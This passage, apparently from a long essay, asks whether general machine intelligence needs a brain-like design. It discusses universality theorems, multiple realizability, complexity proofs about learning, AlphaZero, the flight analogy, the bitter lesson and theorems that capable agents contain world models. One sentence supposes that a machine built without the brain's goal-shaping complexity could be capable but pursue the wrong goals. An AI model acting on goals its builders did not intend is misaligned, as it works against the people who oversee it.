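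They are right that there is no guarantee, but this does not show that general intelligence in a machine is impossible. A brain also has only the past to learn from, and it copes well enough with a changing world. There can still be a function to compute when the context shifts, because an agent in Legg and Hutter's formula responds to its whole history and so can answer the same question differently today and tomorrow. The difficulty is finding a function that will keep working, which is more a problem for people who want to build such a machine than for the claim that one could exist.

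### What the universality theorems prove

The earlier example of adding 37 and 25 by hand, on an abacus and on a chip illustrates the third premise. But general intelligence is much harder than addition, so defenders of the premise often cite two mathematical results.

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. He proved that one such machine can exactly imitate any other, given the other machine's table. Ordinary computers can do the same, within the limits of their memory. So if some Turing machine could compute what a brain computes, a computer with enough time and memory could too.

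According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. This leaves open whether everything a brain does is a mechanical procedure. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, and described a quantum computer that could do this when Turing's machine could not. If Deutsch's principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could simulate a brain.

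Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is only a conjecture. They add that nobody can get the equations for a simulation or measure its starting state, which would have to include the exact state of about 10^26 particles, along with the surroundings they interact with. This is a strong case against simulating a brain particle by particle. But Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody knew the equations and the starting state.

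A simulated brain would be weak evidence that the brain's design is unnecessary, since it would copy that design exactly, using different physical parts. Turing's result is therefore a better reason to think that general intelligence doesn't need nerve cells than to think that it could work with a different design.

The universal approximation theorem applies to networks that share very little with a brain. A network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, if it has enough units and its inputs stay within a fixed range. George Cybenko proved a version of the theorem in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another the same year.

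Squaring a number is an example. Suppose each unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. Adding up ten such units with evenly spaced thresholds gives a line with ten straight pieces, which can follow the curve of x² between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0025. A hundred units reduce the error to 0.000025. Outside that range, the last piece continues in a straight line, so for an input of 3 the ten-unit network gives 4.8 instead of 9.

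The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will be a practical size. Ten steps were plenty for one input, but dividing each of a hundred inputs into ten steps produces 10^100 combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many useful functions have regularities that let a network manage with far fewer units, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for general intelligence. An enormous network would also be very slow. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the capacity of networks to represent functions is not the bottleneck, but they note that the theorem leaves open whether training on a finite amount of data would ever find those weights.

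### Multiple realizability

Philosophers came to the third premise by thinking about animals. Multiple realizability is the thesis that physically different systems can produce the same mental capacity. Hilary Putnam introduced it into the philosophy of mind in a series of papers in the 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. Some philosophers at the time held that pain was identical to a certain kind of brain state. Putnam replied that mammals, reptiles and molluscs have very different brains, so they could all feel pain only if different physical states could produce it. A single animal in pain without that brain state would refute the theory. The encyclopedia also describes a more radical version of the thesis, in which a single nervous system produces the same mental state in physically different ways at different times.

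Two physically different systems can work by the same mechanism. Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, compares two kinds of corkscrew that both work by screwing into the cork and pulling. A spring mousetrap and a glue mousetrap, by contrast, catch mice by different mechanisms. A brain emulation on a silicon chip would likewise use the brain's method in a different material, as the second corkscrew uses the method of the first. To show that general intelligence doesn't need the brain's method, one would need a system that achieves it by a different mechanism.

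William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the same mental state has different physical bases less often than philosophers suppose. Neuroscientists routinely study monkeys to learn how human vision works, which would be pointless if the two species saw in unrelated ways. Bechtel and Mundale also suspected that philosophers had been describing mental states in less detail than brain states. Hunger in a person and hunger in an octopus look like one mental state with two physical bases only if one ignores how differently the two animals behave when they are hungry. Much of the mismatch disappears when the behaviour and the brain are described in equal detail.

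*Neuroscience and multiple realization* (2009) disputes what Bechtel and Mundale conclude from brain mapping. Another problem with their conclusion is that people and monkeys inherited similar brains from a common ancestor, so the similarity doesn't show that vision requires a brain of that kind. Sungsu Kim has pointed out that abilities that evolved separately, as flight did in birds and bats, are a better test.

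In the first book-length study of multiple realization, Polger and Shapiro (2016) doubt that it is widespread in the cognitive sciences. They accept a case as genuine only if two systems do the same thing in relevantly different ways. A difference in colour between two corkscrews doesn't count, and many differences between brains may matter just as little. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists both pairs of critics among those who question how widespread multiple realization is, but describes memory as probably multiply realizable.

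These criticisms weaken the evidence from animals, but the argument about machines may still hold. It requires only one workable design that differs from the brain's. Evolution may have produced few such designs because it modifies existing parts, whereas engineers can start from scratch. The critics give a reason for caution about general intelligence, though, because the clearest examples of different methods for the same job, such as a person and a chip adding two numbers, involve narrow tasks.

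A system without the brain's parts might still need to perform some of the brain's computations. In *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, Page (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that any system that keeps itself going in a changing environment must perform six basic operations, whatever it is made of. These include telling good from bad and telling itself from its surroundings. If the hypothesis is right, designers are free to choose a system's materials but have less choice about what it computes.

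### Whether a machine could learn the right function

Even if another design is possible, somebody has to find it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that cognition may be a form of computation and that many physical systems could carry it out. But they quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and argue that in practice nobody can produce a human-like system by training it on data.

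Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each item of data pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that does human-like things slightly more often than random choice would. If people might do two of ten possible things in a situation, a random choice is human-like 20% of the time, so the program has to do a little better than 20%. They call this task AI-by-Learning.

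They try to prove that no fast method exists for it, where "fast" means that the time needed grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Take a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be very hard in 2022. It consists of samples of questions with yes-or-no answers. Either some short program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to decide which. On a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can do this.
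2. Suppose that there were a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Give it the puzzle's questions and answers as if they were situations and human behaviour.
3. Test the program that it produces on new questions. If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that beats guessing. If not, nothing it finds can pass the test.
4. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Since that is impossible, no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

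Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that scaling up to situations as complex as those people face would take astronomical resources, and that today's AI systems are "decoys" that seem human-like only in undemanding tests.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) shows that the second step is the weak point. The puzzle's answers can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, whereas human behaviour has a lot of structure. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A learning method could work well on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle, and there would then be no contradiction.

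Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would work if one replaced human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet. It would show that no network could learn to classify those photographs, but AlexNet did so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Some patterns are unlearnable, such as the output of certain codes, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is unlearnable in any relevant sense.

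The proof leaves out inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn quickly from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. Children presumably have biases from evolution, and they learn to behave like human beings from limited experience. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and accepts that nobody may ever find the right biases for general intelligence.

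Guerzhoy's reply defeats the proof as it stands. A repaired version would still do little to show that the brain's design is necessary, because the proof covers every method of learning from such data, including a brain-like network. The proof also sets the wrong target for general intelligence. It requires Dr. Ingenia's program to do what a person would do, but a machine that did a person's tasks well in its own way would count as generally intelligent.

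### The objection that language models borrow their intelligence

Language models learned from text that people wrote. Their design may therefore contribute little to their intelligence, and they may mostly be reproducing the intelligence of the human brains that produced the text. If so, they are poor evidence that a design unlike the brain's can produce general intelligence.

AlphaZero is a useful test because it learned without human examples. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and trained a separate network for each by having it play against itself, starting from random weights. For each position, the network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search program used these to explore possible continuations, and usually found better moves than the network had first suggested. Training then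 adjusted the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the search's results and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual outcome. As the network improved, the search produced better moves for it to learn from.

AlphaZero trained for nine hours by playing 44 million games of chess against itself. It then played a thousand games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It could not have learned this ability from human games, because its training included none.

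People still supplied the rules, the search method and the network design for AlphaZero. Board games also suit this kind of training unusually well, because a computer can play millions of them and always determine who won. Few everyday tasks are like that, and a network that had mastered chess could do nothing else. So AlphaZero shows only that a machine can become better than any person at a narrow task without copying people.

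Learning from others also doesn't make an ability less real. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that human intelligence stands out because people learn accurately from one another, so knowledge builds up over generations. Hardly anyone could reinvent algebra alone, but a student who can use it on new problems is good at algebra. By the same standard, a language model that helps improve a result about prime numbers is doing more than repeating what it has read.

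The objection therefore doesn't show that a generally intelligent machine needs a brain-like design, because the source of a system's training data doesn't determine how the system works. It leaves open whether such a machine could have developed without brains to learn from. AlphaZero learned three board games without examples of human play, but no system has yet developed general intelligence without learning from data that people produced.

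## Whether a mind must be understood before one can be built

Someone can accept that a design unlike the brain's could be generally intelligent but doubt that anyone will find it without first learning how intelligence works. David Deutsch, whose principle about simulating physical systems implies that thinking machines are possible, took this position in a 2012 essay. According to io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, he thought six decades of research had achieved virtually nothing and success would require a breakthrough in understanding human thought.

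The builders of a generally intelligent machine might not understand the brain, or might not understand the machine itself. An engineer who writes a chess program by hand knows how the program works but may know nothing about how a grandmaster's brain plays chess. Shepherds were able to breed better sheepdogs by seeing which dogs herded well, without understanding the dogs' brains either before or after the breeding.

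### Birds, brains and planes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that ignorance of the brain is a poor reason to think powerful AI is far away. He was replying to a common pattern of argument, which holds that powerful AI must be a long way off because the brain has some feature that seems important to how it works, nobody knows how to give that feature to a machine, and evolution took a very long time to produce it.

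He imagines the same argument about flight in the late 1800s. An optimist says people will build winged machines soon after engines become strong and light enough. A sceptic answers that nobody knows how birds steer, how they soar for miles without flapping, or how air moves between their feathers. The sceptic is right about all of this, but people built aeroplanes without first answering these questions.

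Kokotajlo's explanation is that evolution would have made the brain complex, efficient and mysterious even if a simple, wasteful design could do the same work. He gives five reasons:

- Size is expensive for an animal. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth more difficult, so evolution favours clever use of a small brain.
- Experience is expensive too. An animal that needed ten times as long to learn would have more time to be eaten before it grew up, so instincts are safer.
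- Natural selection tries out millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it finds intricate improvements at no extra cost.
- Evolved creatures usually puzzle people, even where a simple machine can do the job. Before the Wright brothers flew, people watched buzzards glide from horizon to horizon, and few realized that the birds were riding on rising air.
- A brain without instincts might be very capable and still fail to pursue survival and offspring. Much of the brain's complexity may serve to give an animal the right goals rather than to make it more able.

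The last reason is less reassuring than the others, because a builder who left out that complexity might get a capable machine with the wrong goals.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows where people could disagree. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a simple, very large network would be enough for general intelligence. For Kokotajlo's five reasons, they think there is a 95% chance that the brain would look complex even if such a network were enough, and they are certain it would look complex if not. Learning that the brain is complex then lowers their 30% only to 29%, because 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and 0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.7) is about 0.29. Someone who expected evolution to find a simple design whenever one existed might say 20% instead of 95%, and their estimate would fall from 30% to 8%.

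Kokotajlo guessed that the main obstacle to flight had been the low power-to-weight ratio of engines. His assistant Amogh Nanjajjar then collected figures for engines, mostly from before 1910. The ratio improved over the decades, and aeroplanes appeared at about the time it matched that of bird muscle. The data are rough, since many of the steam figures give the weight of an entire locomotive, many engines had no surviving figures, and the value for birds comes from one species. However, Kokotajlo made his guess before he saw the data.

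He concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first, while engines determined the decade in which it happened. A powerful engine makes design easier because cruder designs will work, and he expects more computing power to help AI designers in the same way. He doesn't claim that making a bad design bigger will rescue it. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times stronger.

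On this view, an objector who calls some feature of the brain a real obstacle has to show both that powerful AI probably needs it and that engineers are unlikely to obtain it soon after they have large enough networks and enough training. In 1895 somebody could have plausibly argued that either energy efficiency or flight control would hold up aviation for a long time. Aeroplanes did not need a bird's efficiency, and although they did need control, engineers soon worked it out.

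### How far the comparison with flight holds

The Wrights had no mathematical theory of why wings produce lift, which physicists were only beginning to develop, but they learned a lot about flight from observation and measurement. They watched how soaring birds keep their balance by twisting their wing tips, and built wings that a pilot could twist with wires. When their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small model wings. This gave them their own reliable table of how much lift each shape produced at each angle.

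A strong engine was also not enough. Samuel Langley, a government-funded rival of the Wrights, had an engine with more than three times the power-to-weight ratio of theirs. His aircraft fell into the Potomac on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew. This fits Kokotajlo's claim about the decade, since two teams had good enough engines at the same time. But somebody still had to solve the other problems, and extra power does not solve all of them. Kokotajlo's example of a crude design that a powerful engine would make possible was a craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. Kokotajlo later acknowledged that this does not work.

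Success is also easier to judge in flight than in intelligence, because anyone can see whether a machine has left the ground, and a balance in a wind tunnel can measure lift. In *Turing's Brainchild*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as an attempt to provide a similar test for thinking. He compares it to the net on a basketball hoop, which settles whether the ball went in. AI researchers have to argue about how good their test is, so they can misjudge their progress in ways that the Wrights could not.

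Flight may not be a typical case. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved once, so intelligence may be harder to produce. Nuclear fusion has gone less well than flight. Physicists have known since the 1930s how the Sun fuses hydrogen, but decades of work have not yet produced a commercial fusion power station. Kokotajlo wanted a wider study of inventions with counterparts in nature, and called flight "weak evidence" that powerful AI will arrive once networks match a brain in size and a human lifetime in training. He was much more confident that lists of unexplained brain features prove little.

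Events since 2021 have supported him on the lists of missing brain features. His sceptic complains that artificial networks learn by backpropagation, lack the brain's glial cells (which support the nerve cells) and grow no new units. All of that is still true of the main language models, but it has not stopped them from becoming useful researchers. Anthropic's model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development work since August 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that abilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives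 METR's range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

The evidence that size and training time are the key variables is more mixed. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was very large, but many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an analyst who believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI used less computing power in the main training stage of GPT-5, released that summer, partly because chips were in short supply and partly because researchers had found cheaper ways to improve performance. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score on its index of abilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around then, companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to reinforcement learning,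 which rewards a system for successful attempts.

AI researchers took some of the ideas in reinforcement learning from psychologists' work on how animals learn. They used these ideas without waiting for a full explanation of animal learning, much as the Wright brothers did with bird flight.

### Training as a search

Turing (1950) expected that people would not fully understand the intelligent machines they built. He estimated that a program able to play the imitation game well would take sixty programmers fifty years to write by hand, and proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it instead. He wrote that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state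 at every moment.

A teacher can manage with so little knowledge because learning, as Turing described it, is a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. His example of a search was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Somebody who starts at 51 and tries each number in turn will reach 81, which is (8 + 1)², on the thirty-first attempt. They must be able to check each answer, but they don't need a theory of which numbers have this property.

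Training a network is also a search that checks each candidate, in this case by measuring its error. Gradient descent uses far more information than trying numbers in order, but the engineer still doesn't need to know what method the finished network will use.

Turing thought teaching by reward and punishment was limited because the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. He said a child learning a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. Predicting text largely avoids this problem because every token in the training text gives the network an error to learn from, and training uses each error to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it.

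Turing also compared his method with evolution. The child machine's structure corresponds to inherited material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He hoped his method would be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it.

Dennett's *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* says that evolution and computers both show "competence without comprehension". Robert Beverly MacKenzie, a nineteenth-century critic of Darwin, complained that on Darwin's theory one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks MacKenzie described the theory correctly and was wrong only to find it absurd. Turing's 1936 work showed something similar about arithmetic. The computers of the time were clerks who understood their work, and Turing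 broke that work into steps so simple that a machine could carry them out with no understanding.

An adding machine understands nothing, but its designer understands addition, whereas in evolution nobody understood anything until brains appeared. Evolution is therefore the better precedent for a system whose makers don't know how it works, and it produced the only undisputed general intelligence. The mathematician Roger Penrose doubted that natural selection alone could produce minds able to judge whether a line of reasoning is valid. Dennett replied that a blind process can build something slightly less blind, which can then improve on itself, through many levels.

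If brains did evolve in this way, a theory of intelligence is not strictly necessary for producing it. This doesn't show that engineers can manage without one, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years and they do not. The neuroscientist Romain Brette gives another reason to be careful when comparing evolution with training. In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, he writes that the genome doesn't list the strengths of a brain's connections. Mutations have much less specific effects, such as making a brain grow larger or fold differently. Setting billions of weights by training is therefore more like what happens to a brain during its lifetime. Evolution is more like the decades researchers spent trying different architectures and training methods, which they understand a fair amount about. Evolution and training are still alike in that both can work without a description of the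 finished brain or network.

Building something without fully understanding it may also be more common than it sounds. Dennett has contrasted Antoni Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona, which Gaudí planned in advance, with a termite mound that looks much like it and had no planner. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* objects that this contrast gives human designers too much credit for foresight. The Wrights, who tested one small wing after another, are a reasonable illustration of this objection.

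### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks that trying to build a theory of thought into AI systems does harm. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power, mainly search and learning, are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

In each of Sutton's examples, built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress stalled, and a simpler method overtook it as computing became cheaper. Computer chess researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In a government-sponsored speech recognition contest in the 1970s, programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the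 human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Vision researchers likewise gave up hand-designed edge and shape detectors for networks that learn their own. Sutton advises building in only the means of making discoveries, because the contents of a mind are too complex for anyone to write down.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people still contribute ingenuity, but in different places. Convolutional networks succeed at recognizing images because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this would need vastly more computation. People also choose the architecture, design the training and label millions of pictures. Brooks also expected the approach to become too expensive, because chips were no longer improving as quickly. So far it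 has not, because companies have paid for more computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year.

Sutton and Brooks agree on more than their titles suggest. Sutton himself mentions convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision networks keep. The knowledge Brooks describes is about photographs, whereas people who say that minds must be understood first usually mean that we need a theory of perception or reasoning. Brooks makes a good case that building AI takes a lot of human understanding, but hardly any of his examples involve such a theory.

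The physical sciences provide a clearer exception to Sutton's rule. Designers of networks that predict the forces between atoms in a molecule can build in the fact that when the molecule turns, the forces turn with it. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who found that networks with this symmetry built in keep their advantage as they grow. Sutton had listed symmetries among the things not to build in. But this symmetry is an exact law of physics, and nobody has an equally exact law of thought to build into a network.

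Studies suggest that progress in AI took both ideas and computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that two changes may explain most of the improvement in language-model training methods between 2017 and 2023. One was the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one step at a time. The other, Chinchilla scaling, was a better way to divide computing power between enlarging the network and training it on more text. Both changes matter more in larger training runs. Neither came from a theory of how minds work, but people had to invent them, and more computing power used on LSTMs would have achieved much less.

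*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show how ideas and computing power can depend on each other. In the model, A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing power. In an extreme case, ability equals A × T while A is less than T, and stays at T² once A reaches T. With T = 10, improving A from 2 to 10 raises ability from 20 to 100, and improving A further adds nothing until T grows. The real dependence may be weaker, because researchers limited to fixed computing power might have looked for methods that suit small training runs.

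Other critics think Sutton's rule depends on conditions that many real tasks don't meet. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) argues that a learning system needs a goal that people can define and measure, and that much of the work inside a company, unlike chess, has no such goal. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that more computing power helps when there is endless data from a world that stays the same, but that simple methods with expert knowledge do better when conditions shift. Both warnings are reasonable for particular uses, but an expert's knowledge can also go out of date, and a system trained on very varied data may have met something like the new conditions before.

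Even people who accept the lesson disagree about what it implies for language models. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* agrees that builders will need to know less about proteins to predict how they fold, but expects that a system will still do better if it specializes in proteins. Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, that language models use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that such learning could start from a language model, and Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice. The recent gains from reinforcement learning are some evidence for Patel's view, because companies made them by training language models further. This evidence is not conclusive, since nobody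 has yet built a comparable system that learned from experience alone.

### What builders cannot predict without a theory

A builder can produce a working machine by trial and error without knowing in advance what it will be able to do. AI companies use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, to forecast quite well how far a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they add computing power. But they can infer little about particular abilities from that average.

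Researchers often measure the error on each token as log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a network gives each such answer a probability of 1 in 100, which is an error of 6.6 bits. If the network learned to add perfectly, that error would fall to zero, but the average over all tokens would fall by only 0.0066 bits, or roughly 0.2% of a typical average of about 3 bits. Researchers could therefore forecast the average almost exactly and still not know whether the next model will be able to add.

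AI progress has both fallen short of and exceeded what companies and their evaluators expected. GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than people expected from its size. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was larger than its own staff had expected, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Abilities also improve unevenly. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch's index in September 2026 and led on mathematics but not on software engineering. Anthropic is still trying to work out how inputs such as computing power relate to the resulting abilities, according to Infobae.

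Faults are just as hard to foresee. Brooks describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had never learned to rely on colour. No engineer had chosen this, and the network's ordinary test results didn't show it.

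An aircraft designer today is in a better position, because he or she can calculate an aircraft's minimum speed and print it in the manual before anyone has flown the aircraft. The lift on a wing is half the air's density, times the speed squared, times the wing's area, times a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. If a light aircraft has a mass of 1,000 kilograms and 16 square metres of wing, and the shape-and-angle number can reach at most 1.5, the aircraft will drop if it flies slower than about 26 metres per second.

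Nobody can list all of a language model's faults in advance, but a partial theory can predict some of them. GPT-4's mistakes in counting letters, for example, were predictable from its training task alone. Builders discover most other faults only through testing or when users run into them.

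## What every generally capable agent must contain, whatever its design

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well on a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts what will follow from an action. We can therefore predict this about such an agent before anyone has tested or designed it.

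People had argued for decades about whether intelligent behavior requires an internal model of the world. Rodney Brooks wrote in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to its surroundings without representing them internally. Defenders of internal models often cited a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that this theorem shows only that a good regulator always responds to the same situation in the same way, a condition that even a device that did the same thing in every situation would meet.

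### Environments, goals and failure rates

The new theorem applies to simplified environments with finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions. Fixed transition probabilities give the chance that taking a particular action in one state leads to another. The agent always observes which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to take a certain action now, or to reach a certain state at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, or choices between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so "go to the kitchen, then to the living room, then back to the charger" has a depth of three.

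The agent's failure rate, δ (delta), measures regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time. This limit has to hold for every goal up to some depth n.

Let p be the true probability of one transition. The theorem says that the agent's choices are enough to work out an estimate, p̂, that satisfies:

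|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The left side is the size of the error, and the right side is its upper limit, which shrinks as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its failure rate stays below 1 for deep enough goals. The formula does not include the agent's architecture or training.

### How choices reveal a probability

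Suppose a robot works in a building where one door sticks. Each push opens the door with probability 0.7, but the robot's tester doesn't know this figure. After each push, the door closes again and the robot returns to it. The tester picks a number k and gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left first and then have at most k out of ten pushes succeed, or turn right first and then have more than k succeed.

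The first turn commits the robot to one option. After that, nothing it does can change how often the door opens, so it has to pick the more likely option at the start.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 7, so the tester infers that the door opens about seven times in ten. The tester only needs to see which way the robot first turns for each k, and never has to watch it push the door. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the tester a model of the whole environment.

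A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the worse option when the chances are close. Turning left at k = 6 gives it a 0.35 chance of success, which is more than half the best available chance of 0.65. Turning left at k = 5 would give it a 0.15 chance, which is less than half of 0.85 and so would exceed the allowed failure rate. Its first left turn must therefore come at 6, 7 or 8, and the tester's estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8. The goal has a depth of 21 (the first turn, plus two sub-goals for each push), and for that depth the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.20. With 1,000 pushes, the maximum error falls to about 0.02.

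An agent's choices reveal much less when its goals end after one step. If the robot only has to open the door in the next step, pushing may be the best action whether it works 70% or 20% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that such choices don't narrow down the probabilities, so an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model.

The guarantee is also weak for rare events. Suppose a push sets off an alarm one time in a thousand. For a robot with a failure rate of 0.5 and goals involving 100 pushes, the formula allows an error of 0.0045, more than four times the alarm's probability. The robot could treat the alarm as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions.

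### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. With the deepest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.031 for those trained on 10,000.

For the most experienced agents, raising the goal depth setting from 10 to 100 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.032, but raising it further to 600 made almost no difference. Most of the remaining error probably comes from the agents' own imperfect knowledge of their environment. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

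Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. But Richens and colleagues had built the agents to plan with an explicit world model. The experiments therefore show that a tester can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, but the only evidence here that agents built without a model acquire one is the proof.

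### Agents that act by chance or cannot see everything

Many real agents choose partly at random, and few observe everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that choose actions at random, the proof requires a failure rate below 0.5. A robot that tossed a coin for its first turn would pass the door test half the time, which is always at least half as often as the best possible robot, so it would meet a limit of 0.5 without any information about the door. A tester can still recover a model when the failure rate is below 0.5, though less accurately.

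Cifuentes also found that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act randomly. The tester can offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the sticky door, a perfect robot would choose three successes in a row (probability 0.343) over a single failure (0.3), but a single failure over four successes in a row (0.240). Those two choices show that p is between 0.68 and 0.73.

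The extension to partial observation is odder, because it applies even to a robot that can't see anything. The goals have no deadline, so the robot can move at random until it has pushed the door ten times, but its first turn still has to depend on how often the door opens. Cifuentes points out that such a robot could achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. The result fails if goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state, and it might also fail if there is a penalty for slowness. Most real tasks have deadlines, so the extension may cover fewer of them than its title suggests.

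In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) studied agents that have to find out which of several environments they are in. They proved that if two environments require different actions at the same place, an agent that does well enough in both must reach that place with different memory contents in each.

One test of this used a corridor that ends in a fork. In one version of the environment the "up" and "down" controls work normally, and in the other they are swapped, but the agent isn't told which version it is in. A network without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, below the 50% it would have got by always committing to one direction. Networks with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. After these networks had tried one branch and come back, a simple statistical test on their internal activity identified the version at least 97% of the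 time.

### A requirement about information, not design

The most successful network with memory was an ordinary one that received its last three steps as extra input. It did slightly better than networks that update a built-in memory at each step, but each kind had only eight training runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The agents needed to keep a particular piece of information, but they could do so in more than one way.

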